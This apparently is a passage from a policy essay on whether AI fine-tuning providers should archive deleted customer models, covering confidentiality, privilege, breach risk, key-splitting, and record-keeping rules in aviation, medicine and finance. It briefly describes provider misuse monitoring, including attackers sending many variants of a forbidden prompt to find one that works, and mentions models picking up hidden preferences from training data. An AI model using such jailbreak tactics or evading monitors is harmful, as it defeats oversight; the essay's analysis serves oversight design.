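American and EU law both protect a trade secret only while its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. An owner can meet this requirement and still give the secret to a supplier who must keep it confidential; otherwise companies could hardly use cloud services. The US Supreme Court explained in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) that owners lose a secret when they disclose it to people who have no duty to protect it. A forensic copy therefore doesn't by itself weaken a trade secret, provided the duty of confidentiality lasts at least as long as the copy.

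Some contracts might not meet that condition. Thinking Machines Lab's general confidentiality duty ends five years after the contract does, and some American courts have held that information loses its protection when a time-limited duty expires. The company avoids this problem by making the duty perpetual for trade secrets. A provider that kept copies for years under a time-limited duty would put its customers' secrets at risk.

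A rival accused of stealing the lender's methods could also argue that the lender was careless, because it let copies build up at a supplier without asking who could open them. This argument would probably fail if the archive had written rules and logged access, but it would be stronger if the archive was informal and the lender had never asked about it.

### Privileged material and demands from outsiders

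The law firm has a harder problem because of privilege, which in the United States protects confidential communications between lawyers and clients. Showing those communications to an outsider can end that protection. Courts generally accept that lawyers need suppliers, so training a model under a strict business contract should be safe, but the supplier's own rights over the material can matter. In *United States v. Heppner* (February 2026), a federal judge in New York held that a defendant's exchanges with Anthropic's Claude were not privileged, partly because the privacy policy let Anthropic collect them and disclose them to third parties. The defendant had used the chatbot on his own initiative, so the case is quite different from a law firm's. Still, an archive clause that let outside investigators open the firm's model would give opponents a reason to argue that the material in it is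 not privileged.

Clients may not have agreed to an archive either. In 2024 the American Bar Association advised lawyers to get clients' informed consent before entering client information into AI tools that learn from it. A client's consent to the use of a drafting tool doesn't clearly cover letting somebody keep a copy for a year after the firm deletes the tool.

Once a copy exists, people who have nothing to do with an incident can demand it. In a dispute over a poached employee, the lender's rival might ask for the adapter to check whether the lender trained it on stolen scripts. Thinking Machines Lab promises to warn customers of such demands where the law allows, so that they can object. A federal judge may also block or narrow a subpoena that would expose a trade secret. But objections don't always succeed. During its lawsuit with *The New York Times*, OpenAI told users that the newspaper's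 outside lawyers and the technical consultants they hired could read the conversations it handed over.

The most reliable defence against having to hand over data is to keep none. Tom's Guide's *20 million ChatGPT logs are to be shown in court* describes the case of Windscribe, whose VPN service hides users' internet addresses. Its chief appeared before a Greek court in April 2025 because one of its users had allegedly committed a crime. Windscribe kept no logs, so it had no data on the user to hand over, and the court threw the case out. Privacy advocates would welcome that outcome, but anyone harmed by the user probably would not. AI providers face the same choice about whether to keep copies of fine-tuned models, except that their customers have legitimate secrets and borrowers have losses to recover.

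### Theft from a central archive

The archive of 100,000 adapters described earlier takes up 41 TB, which fits on two large hard drives. Suppose such an archive has a 1% chance of a complete breach each year. The expected loss is 1,000 models a year, the same as if every customer kept its own copy with its own 1% risk. With separate copies, the number stolen each year would nearly always be between 900 and 1,100, while a single archive would lose nothing in most years but all 100,000 models in a year with a breach. A more valuable target also attracts more skilled thieves, though a large provider probably has better security than a small lender.

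Keeping a copy also gives thieves more time to steal the model. The lender used its model for two months. If the provider keeps a copy for a year afterwards, thieves have fourteen months to steal it, seven times as long.

The provider can reduce the damage by encrypting each adapter with a separate key, storing the keys elsewhere, and keeping the archive disconnected from the systems that serve customers. An adapter for a closed model such as GPT-4.1 is nearly useless to a thief who doesn't have the base model, so the provider should store the two separately. Adapters for open models need more protection, because anyone can download the base model.

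Outside suppliers add risk. PYMNTS's *OpenAI and Vendor Mixpanel Face Lawsuit After Data Breach* reports that a California resident sued OpenAI and its analytics supplier Mixpanel after the companies disclosed a breach in November 2025. Thinking Machines Lab's terms disclaim most responsibility for the companies whose infrastructure it uses, including those that store customers' data.

Customers would also bear most of the cost of a breach. Thinking Machines Lab limits its liability to $100 or the last twelve months' fees, whichever is greater, with exceptions for gross negligence, violations of the law and a few other cases. The older OpenAI terms set a similar limit, even for breaches of confidentiality. If the lender had paid $2,000 for fine-tuning, it could normally recover no more than that, even if a leak gave its methods to every competitor. A provider that wants customers to accept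 an archive should probably offer to pay more if it leaks.

### Copyright and deleted models

Customers may also have trained on material that somebody else owns. For example, a publisher might license crime novels to a games company for fine-tuning, with the licence ending on 31 December. The company deletes its model on time, but the provider keeps a forensic copy.

Whether that copy infringes the publisher's copyright depends partly on whether the weights contain the novels. In *GEMA v. OpenAI*, a Munich court treated the memorised lyrics of nine songs as reproductions under copyright law. By that reasoning, an adapter that can output a chapter contains a copy of it, and the provider would need permission to duplicate the adapter. By the London High Court's reasoning in *Getty Images v. Stability AI*, a case about photographs, however, the archive contains no copy of the novels.

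The two courts dealt with different models and applied different laws, so the rulings don't directly contradict each other. Providers that operate in both countries would have to plan for the stricter ruling. German law lets people copy works for use in proceedings before a court or public authority, which would probably cover a copy saved for an actual case but is much less likely to cover an archive built before any case exists.

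### How customers reacted to 30-day retention

No provider seems to have tried archiving customers' deleted models, so nobody knows how many customers would leave if one did. The nearest evidence is a 2026 dispute over zero data retention, but it concerned prompts and outputs, and the resulting systems do not preserve fine-tuned models.

On 9 June, Anthropic began keeping all prompts and outputs from its most capable models for 30 days, including those of business customers who had zero data retention. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* (2026) explains that some attacks are visible only across many requests, such as when an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden prompt, hoping one will work. Anthropic's staff could not read the stored conversations by default. A small group of approved reviewers could read them in limited circumstances, such as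 when an automated system flagged something, and a tamper-proof log recorded each access. Anthropic deleted the data after 30 days unless its systems had flagged it or the law required keeping it.

These safeguards are fairly strong, and many of them would suit an archive of models, but they were not enough for many regulated customers. According to CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*, banks, healthcare providers and law firms had been unable to adopt the models. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* explains that a bank that let Anthropic store its data would have to notify its own customers, rewrite contracts and satisfy internal rules on sensitive material. Rules also limit who may see some material, such as privileged legal documents and drug safety reports.

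Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* quotes an August risk report in which Anthropic predicted that the rule would be unpopular and could hurt its business, "especially if competitors do not follow".

On 19 August its main competitor, OpenAI, announced a different approach. *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) previewed Private Safety Processing, in which the conversations stay on the customer's own systems. OpenAI was also developing an option to store them itself, encrypted with keys that only the customer controls. In both versions, automated software looks for patterns across related conversations. If it finds a problem, the customer gets the full alert, while OpenAI learns only the category and severity, which it can use to decide whether to act against the account. A customer who appeals can choose to share the conversations.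 OpenAI still keeps images flagged as possible child sexual abuse material for manual review, because US law requires it to report them.

Anthropic changed course on 1 September, twelve weeks after its rule took effect. In *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, the company said it had designed a new system, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, with more than 100 customers, including security chiefs from large US banks. A representative of the security chiefs said their questions included "who holds the data, who holds the keys". The system entered public beta in late November.

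*Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a monitoring service that transfers each conversation to the customer's own cloud storage and encrypts it with the customer's keys. Neither Anthropic nor the cloud company retains a copy. Automated software analyses the stored conversations for patterns of misuse. When it finds one, it creates a "Safety Case", containing no prompts or responses, for the customer's security team. On Amazon Bedrock and Google's managed service, the cloud company runs the monitoring rather than Anthropic.

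| | Who stores the conversations | Whose staff can read them | Who receives an alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's June rule | Anthropic, or the cloud company on some services | Approved reviewers, in limited circumstances | Anthropic |
| OpenAI's Private Safety Processing | Customer, or OpenAI under the customer's keys | Customer's | Customer in full; OpenAI sees category and severity |
| Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards | Customer | Customer's | Customer |

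The two newer systems are designed to detect misuse, and would help much less with an investigation months later. The analyst Sanchit Vir Gogia said in CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026) that OpenAI's design is not a forensic record, and that zero data retention moves the forensic burden to the customer without removing it. US prosecutors may now ask whether a company that chose such an arrangement kept other evidence. Anthropic's customers also store the data under their own retention policies, according to The Stack's *Anthropic's new Mythos and Fable models*. If a customer's own managers are responsible for the misuse, they may be able to read the alert and later delete the conversations that triggered it.

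Help Net Security concluded that customers had objected to who did the review rather than to review itself. They accepted storage and automated monitoring once their own staff controlled access. This suggests that many customers would tolerate a forensic copy if the provider couldn't open it alone.

But the evidence is limited, because Anthropic consulted large companies that wanted its best models and had staff to handle the alerts. A small lender might prefer to leave everything to the provider. An adapter also differs from a conversation log in that the provider already stores it while the customer uses it, so keeping it longer doesn't give another company access to the data. On the other hand, 30 days is much shorter than the year or more that investigators might want.

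The dispute also suggests that a voluntary archive might not last. Anthropic considered 30-day retention essential for detecting attacks, yet gave it up for many of the customers who objected. Businesses provide most of Anthropic's revenue, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Revises Enterprise Data Retention Policy After Customer Pushback*. An archive would benefit the provider less directly than 30-day retention, because it would mainly help regulators and people harmed by other companies' models. A provider would probably drop it even sooner under customer pressure, unless the law required competitors to keep archives too.

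### Six ways to hold a forensic copy

The choice of who holds the file and who holds the key determines who can read the model and who can destroy it. A provider would normally encrypt an adapter with a random 32-byte key. The file is useless without that key, so destroying the key destroys the evidence as thoroughly as deleting the 0.41 GB file.

The table compares six arrangements in four situations.

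| Who holds the copy | Customer is the wrongdoer | Provider is at fault | A victim sues | Thieves breach the archive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Provider, with its own keys | Copy survives | Provider could delete or replace it | Victim can subpoena the provider | They can read every model if they also get the keys |
| Customer | Customer can delete it | Copy survives, if the customer was allowed to have it | Victim depends on the customer to produce it | They get one customer's models |
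| Provider, under the customer's key | Customer can destroy the key | Provider can delete the file but not read it | Victim needs both companies to cooperate | They get unreadable files |
| Provider, with a key split three ways | Provider and an outside trustee can open it | Provider could still delete the file | Court can order any two key holders to cooperate | They also need two parts of the key |
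| Independent escrow agent | Copy survives | Copy survives, but a closed base model stays with the provider | Court can order the agent to produce it | They may get several providers' models |
| Regulator | Copy survives | Copy survives, with the same problem | Secrecy rules may delay access | They may get a whole industry's models |

If the provider holds both the copy and the keys, investigating the lender is simple. The provider has no strong reason to protect the lender, but it has a conflict of interest when the fault may be its own. It could let independent examiners work on its premises, much as OpenAI already does with four outside organisations, including METR and Apollo Research. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes rules for a secure on-site environment, conflicts of interest and disputes. However, those organisations assess OpenAI's own models, and customers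 would still have to trust the provider not to look at their models.

Giving the customer the copy solves the confidentiality problem and protects the customer against a dishonest provider, but it fails when the customer is to blame. Suppose a manager at the lender discovers the false promise on 20 April and realises what the refunds would cost. If the lender has the only copy, the manager can delete it and call the deletion routine. The borrowers would then have to prove that the lender had a duty to keep it.

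Providers of closed models won't want to hand over adapters in readable form, but they could give the customer an encrypted file and keep the key. The customer could not read the adapter, and the provider could not secretly replace the file. However, the customer could still destroy the evidence by deleting the file, as could the provider by deleting the key.

Keeping the file at the provider, encrypted with the customer's key, resembles OpenAI's storage option for conversations. A thief or a rival with a subpoena would get only encrypted data from the provider, but the manager could still destroy the evidence by deleting the key. Amazon's key service delays deletion by at least seven days, which might help if somebody at the lender objected immediately, but not if the first complaint arrived six months later.

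Customer keys also can't prove that the provider kept no other copy, since it had the adapter in readable form while the model was running. And an investigator can't test the model until somebody decrypts it. Trusted hardware could decrypt it without showing the weights to the provider's staff. But in the conference talk *Improving Safety with Privacy*, OpenAI engineer Tetali lists incidents and appeals among the challenges for systems that restrict human access in this way.

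### Splitting the key

A method that the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979 divides a key so that no one person can use or destroy it. Let K be the key, written as a number, and p a prime number larger than K. The software picks a random number a and computes three shares:

f(x) = K + ax (mod p), for x = 1, 2 and 3

The provider gets f(1), the customer gets f(2) and an independent trustee gets f(3). These shares are points on a straight line, and the key K is the line's height at zero. Any two shares determine the line and therefore K, but one share reveals nothing about K because, for every possible value of K, there is a line through that point.

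With p = 97, K = 42 and a = 17, the provider's share is 59, the customer's is 76 and the trustee's is 93. The provider and the customer can recover the key by computing 2 × 59 − 76 = 42. If the customer refuses, the provider and the trustee can compute (3 × 59 − 93) ÷ 2 = 42. A real key would have up to 78 digits.

This also protects against accidents. If each holder has a 5% chance of losing its share, and the losses are independent, the chance that at least two lose theirs is

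3 × 0.05² − 2 × 0.05³ ≈ 0.7%

By the same calculation, if a thief has a 5% chance of stealing each share, the chance of stealing enough to open the file is also about 0.7%. A key with one holder would have a 5% chance of being lost and a 5% chance of being stolen. Requiring two holders out of two would make theft harder, but it would make loss almost twice as likely as with one holder and let either company block an investigation.

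With a split key, the provider and the trustee can still open the copy if the manager deletes the lender's share. Neither can open it alone, so the lender keeps most of its confidentiality, but they could open it together without telling the lender. The contract should therefore require a court order or the lender's consent before they do, and the provider and the trustee should log every use of their shares.

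The provider can still delete the encrypted file, so the trustee should have a second copy, which would cost about ten cents a year to store. If the saved model would embarrass both companies, they could also agree to destroy their shares of the key, leaving the trustee with a file that nobody can open. Giving a fourth share to a court or regulator would prevent this, because the trustee and the fourth holder could then recover the key without either company. But more pairs of holders could then open the model, so customers might reasonably resist a fourth share.

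If the provider's ordinary software creates the key, the provider could secretly keep a copy of the whole key when it distributes the shares. Trusted hardware could generate and split the key instead. The risk is probably a minor concern for most customers, since they already trust the provider with the running model.

### Escrow, regulators and deposited hashes

An escrow agent is a neutral company that stores something and releases it under agreed conditions. Software companies already deposit source code with such agents so that customers can maintain a product if its maker goes bankrupt. An agent could hold adapters similarly. It would have little reason to favour the lender, though it might have some reason to favour a provider that paid its fees. An agent that served several providers would also be a larger target than any one provider's archive, so it should receive only encrypted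 files and at most one share of each key.

An escrow agent, like an independent examiner, could run an adapter for an open model without the provider's help but would need the provider to run one for a closed model. For closed models, escrow keeps the provider from deleting the customer's part of the model, but investigators would still need the provider to run it.

A regulator would be harder for either company to influence, but compulsory deposits raise other problems. In *Monsanto*, which concerned pesticide data that companies had submitted to get their products approved, the Supreme Court held that the US government could owe compensation if it had promised to keep the data secret and then disclosed it or used it for competitors' benefit. Governments also suffer breaches. In 2015 the US Office of Personnel Management disclosed that intruders had stolen background-check records on 21.5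 million people. A regulator with every lender's, hospital's and law firm's model would hold one of the country's most sensitive archives, mostly about companies under no suspicion.

Depositing only a hash avoids most of this. The hashes of 100,000 models take up 3.2 MB, and a thief could learn almost nothing from them. If the lender holds the model and the regulator holds the hash, the lender can't pass off a cleaner version as the original, but it can still delete the model.

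The deposit would discourage deletion mainly if the lender also had a duty to keep the file. If the lender then couldn't produce a file matching the hash, that would be good evidence that it had broken the duty, and a court or regulator could penalise it. A contract with the provider could create the duty, but this would help the borrowers only if the contract let them enforce it. Without any duty, the unmatched hash would show only that the lender had deleted a file it had no obligation to keep.

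For a model like the lender's, the best arrangement is probably a split key, with encrypted copies at the provider and the trustee and a hash in a public log. The extra storage would cost little, so the main expenses would be the trustee's staff and the legal work. The law firm might reject even this, because a court could order the provider and the trustee to open a model containing clients' secrets. American courts sometimes appoint a neutral lawyer to remove privileged documents from seized files before investigators read them. Such a lawyer could supervise tests of the firm's model and withhold answers that revealed privileged material. This would be slower than sorting documents, since nobody can list in advance everything the model might repeat.

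## What record-keeping rules in other industries show

No AI provider seems to keep an archive of deleted models, so evidence on whether one would help has to come from industries that already save material for investigators. Five sets of US rules are useful comparisons.

| | What is kept | Who keeps it | For how long | Who may open it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aviation | Cockpit sound and flight measurements | Airline, on the aircraft | Last 2 hours of sound, or 25 on newer aircraft | Accident investigators, then the airline |
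| Medicines | Samples of each batch | Manufacturer | Usually 1 year past the expiry date | Manufacturer and government inspectors |
| Securities | Records of trades, accounts and messages | Broker | Mostly 3 or 6 years | Regulators |
| Vehicles | Speed, braking and similar readings | The car's own memory | 5 seconds before a crash, rising to 20 | Owner, or others with consent or a court order |
| Online communications | Copies of accounts and reported material | Internet company | 90 days, renewable once; 1 year for reported child-abuse material | Authorities with legal process |

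### Cockpit recorders

An airliner's cockpit voice recorder stores the crew's conversation and other sounds, including alarms. The recorders introduced in 1966 held 30 minutes. Most of the roughly 23,000 US aircraft that must carry a voice recorder need to keep only the last two hours, and the recorder erases anything older. The Federal Aviation Administration's *25-Hour Cockpit Voice Recorder (CVR) Requirement, New Aircraft Production* (2026) raises the minimum to 25 hours for new aircraft. A 2024 law also requires airlines to refit their existing airliners by May 2030.

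The change follows a series of lost recordings. In July 2017 an Air Canada jet with permission to land at San Francisco lined up with a taxiway where four airliners were waiting. It descended to 100 feet and flew over them. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the independent agency that investigates such events, heard about it 46 hours later, after the recorder had erased the crew's conversation. The lender's regulator had the same problem, with a gap of six months instead of two days. The NTSB still identified several serious safety issues, but it had no direct evidence of how the pilots made their decisions.

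The NTSB has listed 14 events between 2003 and 2018 in which the recorder had erased the relevant period, and at least 14 more since. This is good evidence that short recordings hamper investigations, but longer recordings would not always solve the problem. In 2013 the NTSB learned of a control problem in Austin four days after it happened, by which time even a 25-hour recorder might have erased the relevant period.

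There is much less evidence that longer recordings prevent accidents. The FAA admits that it lacks the data to estimate how much the rule will reduce risk. It puts the cost at no more than $69.7 million over 20 years, and US transport officials value preventing one death at $13.7 million. The FAA concludes that preventing five deaths at any time in those 20 years would justify the rule. But it discounted the costs by 7% a year and apparently did not discount the benefits. On the same basis, a death prevented in the last year would be worth

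$13.7 million ÷ 1.07²⁰ ≈ $3.5 million

so the rule would have to prevent about 20 deaths if they all came at the end. That is still a fairly low bar for a whole country's aviation over two decades. Similar reasoning supports saving adapters, because an archive that costs ten cents per model per year needs to help only occasionally. Neither calculation counts the loss of privacy.

Of the 114 comments on the FAA's proposal, 37 raised privacy. Pilots and their unions feared leaks, disciplinary action and prosecution. Some also thought crews would speak less openly, which could cause accidents. US law addresses some of these fears. The FAA may not use a voice recording to fine pilots or take away their licences, the NTSB may not publish the audio, and courts restrict its use in lawsuits. The FAA says it knows of no case in which it misused a recording, but it cannot control what an airline does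 with a returned recorder.

The 2015 crash of a Germanwings flight in the Alps showed both the value of a recording and the risk of a leak. Within two days, the voice recorder revealed that the co-pilot had locked the captain out of the cockpit. In about the same time, someone described the recording to *The New York Times*, before prosecutors had told the public.

In aviation, the NTSB, an independent agency with its own laboratory and staff, looks for the causes of accidents without deciding who should pay. Pilots accept recorders partly for that reason. The lender's borrowers want their money back, so an investigation of their case would be about fault from the start, and no agency like the NTSB exists to run it. An airline also records its own crew at work, whereas an AI provider would be keeping something that belongs at least partly to a customer.

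### Reserve samples of medicines

The rules for medicines are the closest match to a forensic copy, because manufacturers keep some of the product itself. The Code of Federal Regulations (2013) requires them to keep a sample from each lot in each shipment of an active ingredient. The sample must normally be at least twice the amount needed for the required tests, except those for sterility and fever-causing contamination. For most medicines, the manufacturer keeps it until a year after the expiry date of the last batch containing that ingredient. According to Global Key Solutions' *Q&A With the Experts* (2025), the rule also covers each batch of the finished product. Under eCFR's *General requirements*, manufacturers must also keep production records for at least a year after expiry. An investigator should therefore have both the product and its records, much like an adapter and its manifest.

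The heparin contamination of 2008 shows why investigators need the product itself as well as its paperwork. Patients in the United States had severe allergic reactions to this blood thinner, and some died. Chemists compared suspect lots with clean ones and found a cheap substance, oversulfated chondroitin sulfate, which the standard tests couldn't detect. The paperwork would have shown only that the lots had passed. Similarly, a training file can look harmless even when the model trained on it has picked up a hidden preference. Some of the heparin they tested probably came from recalled stock, so the case supports keeping the product more than it supports this particular rule.

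Another US rule guards against companies swapping evidence. In the late 1980s, investigators found that some makers of generic drugs had secretly submitted the brand-name product for testing in place of their own. Since 1993, laboratories that test generic drugs against brand-name ones have had to keep samples of what they gave volunteers, generally for at least five years. The company that paid for the test may not keep the samples instead. An independent trustee with a copy of the lender's adapter would serve the same purpose.

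However, many laboratories have not complied. FDA's *Retention Samples* lists missing samples among the most common findings in the agency's inspections of these sites. A legal duty to keep fine-tuned models would probably also need inspections, since an outsider can't tell from a provider's website whether its archive is complete or the files still load.

Under a third rule, as published on FindLaw, makers of vaccines and other biological products must keep samples of each lot for at least six months past expiry. Allergy products prepared to a doctor's prescription are exempt. A provider might ask for a similar exemption because it also makes each fine-tuned model to order, but a prescribed product normally goes to one patient, while the lender's model could have advised thousands of borrowers.

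In some ways a model is easier to keep than a medicine. Tests use up a reserve sample, which may also decay, whereas examiners can copy an adapter perfectly and test it as often as they like. But they also need the adapter's base model, system prompt and serving software, while chemists can test a tablet without the factory that made it. Chemists can also compare the tablet with a written specification, but there was probably no specification for what the lender's assistant should tell borrowers. Most importantly, a reserve sample contains no patient's medical history, so a drug company can keep one from every batch without the privacy problems that the hospital's adapter raises.

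### Brokers' records and write-once storage

Broker-dealers buy and sell securities for clients or for themselves. Rule 17a-4 of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) requires them to keep their main trading and account records for six years and business messages for three. The SEC and the industry's own regulatory body can demand these records, usually without going to court.

Before 2022, a firm that kept the records electronically had to use write-once storage, which nobody can alter or erase. The SEC kept this option and added an audit-trail alternative. The law firm Vedder Price describes the alternative as a system that can recreate an original record after somebody alters, overwrites or erases it. Firms must also be able to produce records in a form that regulators can search and sort. The older rule required an outside party to have access to the storage, so that regulators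 could get the records if the firm refused to provide them. Firms can now name a senior executive in this role instead, which is cheaper but offers less protection against a dishonest firm.

The audit trail does not have to cover everything. WilmerHale's *SEC Adopts Amendments to Electronic Recordkeeping Requirements for Broker-Dealers* (2022) explains, for example, that a firm must preserve its daily list of trades but not each version of the list as trades come in during the day. A similar rule for AI would have to specify whether checkpoints and old system prompts count as records or drafts. A rule that covered only the final model would miss the case in which the lender deployed an earlier checkpoint.

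Preserved messages have helped some investigations. In 2012 regulators used traders' emails and chats to show that Barclays had tried to manipulate LIBOR, a benchmark interest rate, though Rule 17a-4 didn't cover all of those messages. But employees who know their employer saves everything may talk elsewhere. From late 2021 the SEC fined more than 100 firms over $2 billion in total because employees had discussed business on personal phones and the firms had not kept the messages. The fines show that the practice was widespread, but not whether the missing messages would have exposed wrongdoing.

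Customers of a fine-tuning service could avoid an archive even more easily. A lender that didn't want anyone to keep a copy of its model could fine-tune an open model on its own servers or download an adapter and run it elsewhere.

A firm can also keep complete records that are false. Bernard Madoff's firm gave SEC examiners invented trading records for years. In 2009 the SEC's inspector general found that the agency had never confirmed the trades with an outside party, a step that could have exposed the fraud. Write-once storage would not have helped, because the records were false when the firm created them. This is another reason to deposit a model's hash outside the provider as soon as training ends.

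Brokers hold a lot of information about clients, so on privacy these rules are a closer comparison for a model archive than the rules for medicines are. But a broker's records mostly describe transactions in which it took part. A provider runs the lender's model but took no part in the staff calls in the training file, and by archiving the model it would be storing those calls, in compressed form, for someone else's investigation.

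### Crash recorders in cars

Most new cars have an event data recorder. It monitors speed, braking and the accelerator continuously but saves the readings only around a crash. Under the US standard, a change in speed of 8 km/h within 150 milliseconds usually triggers the recorder, which must then save readings from the five seconds before the crash. In December 2024 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) adopted a rule to extend this to 20 seconds, with ten readings a second instead of two.

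Carmakers can choose whether to install event data recorders in cars sold in the US, but those that do must follow a federal standard and ensure that a tool for reading the data is commercially available. In 2019, NHTSA dropped a plan to make recorders compulsory because nearly all new cars already had one. Carmakers had their own reasons to install them, such as finding out whether airbags had worked. AI providers have less to gain from keeping customers' old models, so voluntary adoption by carmakers is weak evidence that providers would keep those models voluntarily.

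The recorders helped investigators when drivers complained that their Toyotas were accelerating by themselves. In 2010 NHTSA read the data from 58 crashed cars and found no sign of braking in 35 of them, which suggested that many drivers had pressed the wrong pedal. A study with NASA then found no electronic fault that explained the reports. But in 2013 an Oklahoma jury held Toyota liable for a fatal crash after a software expert examined the car's source code and testified that it was defective. The recorder showed what the car did in the last few seconds, but experts needed the software to investigate why. Similarly, investigators with only the conversation logs from the lender's assistant could see what it said but would struggle to find out why without the model.

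Recorders may also improve safety by changing how people behave. In a study of vehicle fleets published in 2000, Wouters and Bos estimated that fitting recorders reduced accidents by about 20%. This is one of the few measured effects of any kind of record retention, but it may not carry over to AI. The drivers knew their employers could check their driving, and they could respond by braking earlier. A lender that knew its model would be kept might test it more carefully before launch, but nobody has measured whether this happens.

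Under the Driver Privacy Act of 2015, the data in a car's crash recorder belongs to the car's owner or, if the car is leased, to the person leasing it. Other people generally need that person's consent or a court order, with exceptions for emergency medical care and for federal safety investigations and research that protect the owner's identity. The Act covers only the crash recorder, not data the car transmits separately. In January 2025 the Federal Trade Commission accused General Motors of selling such data, on drivers' locations and habits, without proper consent. A rule that protected customers' adapters but not their logs and training files would leave a similar gap.

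The crash trigger makes this design acceptable to most drivers because the recorder permanently saves only a few seconds of driving. A sensor can easily detect a crash, but a polite false statement about late fees produces no such signal. In the lender's case, six months passed before anyone complained.

### Preservation at the government's request

American investigators can also have an online account's records preserved while they apply for a court order or warrant. Under section 2703(f), part of the U.S. Code's *Required disclosure of customer communications or records*, an internet company must preserve "records and other evidence in its possession" when a government agency asks, even without a judge's approval. The company must keep them for 90 days, and for another 90 if the agency renews the request. Meta's *Preservation requests* explains that Meta takes a temporary snapshot of the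 account and discloses nothing from it until it receives valid legal process.

This power might already apply to fine-tuned models. It covers companies that offer computer storage or processing to the public, which probably includes a fine-tuning service, and an adapter could reasonably count as "other evidence". If the provider had still held the lender's adapter in November, a government regulator could perhaps have sent a letter requiring the provider to preserve it. But the power covers only what the company has when the request arrives, so it could not have helped with a model that the lender deleted in May.

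Agencies often make preservation requests. Apple's *Transparency Report* lists 9,298 from the United States in the second half of 2025. They named 33,778 accounts, and Apple preserved data from 26,224 of them. AI companies receive far fewer. Anthropic's *Government Requests Report* lists seven over the same six months, covering 29 accounts. Neither company reports how many preserved accounts later produced useful evidence, so the figures don't measure how much the requests help investigators.

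The ease of making a request is also the main objection to the power. *The Fourth Amendment Limits of Internet Content Preservation* (Kerr, 2021) reports that American authorities have hundreds of thousands of accounts copied each year, usually without any specific reason to suspect the owner, who rarely finds out. Kerr argues that copying an account is a seizure under the US Constitution, because the owner can no longer delete the data, and that it should normally require probable cause. The main counterargument is that the owner can still use the account as before and nobody in government has read anything.

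The courts have not clearly settled this. Kerr (2023), in *Model Motion to Suppress Contents of an Internet Account*, describes how a federal appeals court rejected a challenge in April 2022, then removed that part of its opinion in October and left the question open. The argument would also apply to fine-tuned models if a government required providers to keep them all. By Kerr's reasoning, a customer loses control when somebody makes a copy that the customer can't delete, even if no investigator opens it.

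### Reported child-abuse material

A stricter rule covers child sexual abuse material. A US provider that learns of apparent abuse material on its service must report it to the CyberTipline, run by the nonprofit National Center for Missing & Exploited Children. According to PolicyRisk, a website that summarises US law, companies need not search their users' content for it. A company with at least 100 million monthly users that knowingly fails to report can be fined up to $850,000 for a first offence and up to $1 million after that.

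Submitting a report automatically starts a preservation period, which used to be 90 days. Stanford's *How to Fix the Online Child Exploitation Reporting System* explains that reports took so long to process that companies had often deleted the material before police contacted them. The U.S. Congress responded to such problems with the *Revising Existing Procedures On Reporting via Technology Act* (2024), which extended the period to a year. The act also lets companies keep the material longer to combat child exploitation, and requires them to store it in line with a federal cybersecurity framework.

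The Stanford finding is probably the clearest evidence from the five industries that a retention period can be too short for the investigators it is meant to help. It doesn't show that a year is long enough, or how many more cases police now solve.

In 2018, amendments listed in the U.S. Code's *Reporting requirements of providers* extended preservation under this law beyond the reported images to other reasonably accessible content that may give context about the material or the person reported. If a customer fine-tuned an image model and used it to make the reported images, the model might well count as such content. That would make this law the closest in the US to a duty to preserve a customer's weights, although it is unclear whether any provider or court has read it that way.

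Because of this law, OpenAI keeps flagged images even for customers with zero data retention. As OpenAI words it, the exception covers only images of possible child sexual abuse, so it would not apply to a text assistant that gave bad advice about debt.

OpenAI also reserves a broader power, which it calls Safety Retention, to withdraw zero data retention for particular customers and models if this is reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent severe risks. It must first tell the customer in writing, and may then keep and review content that its classifiers flag as a possible violation. The notice is fair to innocent customers, but it gives guilty ones time to stop or move to another service. The power applies to future conversations and would not recover an old model.

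Automatic flags are sometimes wrong. In 2022 *The New York Times* reported on a father in San Francisco who had photographed his young son's infection for a doctor. Google's software flagged the pictures, and Google closed his account and reported him. The police investigated and cleared him, but Google refused to restore the account. A provider that kept models only when software flagged them would need a way for customers to appeal, and would still miss harms its software wasn't designed to detect.

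### Keeping other people's material

A general archive of deleted models would differ from all of these arrangements in at least one important way.

| | Whose material | What starts the saving | Who investigates | Other people's personal data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cockpit recorders | Airline's own | Switching on the aircraft | Independent agency | Mainly the crew's |
| Medicine samples | Manufacturer's own | Making each batch | Manufacturer, then regulator | None |
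| Brokers' records | Broker's own, about its clients | Doing business | Regulators | Clients' |
| Crash recorders | Car owner's | A crash | Police, insurers, sometimes a federal agency | Mainly the driver's |
| Preserved accounts | Customer's | A government request | Police or another agency | Anyone who wrote to the customer |
| Reported abuse material | Customer's | The company's own report | Police | Victims' and suspects' |
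| Archive of all deleted models | Customer's, at least in part | Deletion | Nobody in particular | Often, from the training file |

Airlines, drug companies and brokers routinely keep evidence, but mostly about their own work. Internet companies hold their customers' material, and US rules require them to preserve it only after somebody makes a request or finds something illegal. Routine saving of customers' material is much rarer. Europe's laws on telecoms records were the best-known attempt to require it, but the EU's Court of Justice rejected most of them.

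A provider could answer that a fine-tuned model is partly its own product, because it supplied the base model, ran the training and sold the model's answers. On that view, keeping a copy is more like a drug company keeping a reserve sample than like copying somebody's email account. This argument is fairly strong for a model trained on product descriptions, which contains little information about people, but weak for the hospital's model, because most of what the provider would be adding to its archive came from patients' notes.

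The lack of an investigator may be a bigger practical problem than the lack of saved models. Cockpit recordings are useful largely because the NTSB can collect them quickly and has experts who can interpret them. The SEC had staff and legal powers in Madoff's case and still missed the fraud for years. Even if providers saved every adapter, the borrowers would still need an investigator with the authority to demand the lender's model, the skill to run it and a reason to look into a dispute over late fees.

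## What should trigger retention, and how long it should last

Aircraft operators, drug manufacturers and securities firms know in advance what they must keep and when they may discard it. Providers of fine-tuning would need to know the same. They could keep nothing, keep everything for years, or choose something in between, and there is a reasonable argument for each.

### Six policies, from least to most

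| Policy | Closest existing practice or proposal | What the lender's regulator would find on 1 November |
|---|---|---|
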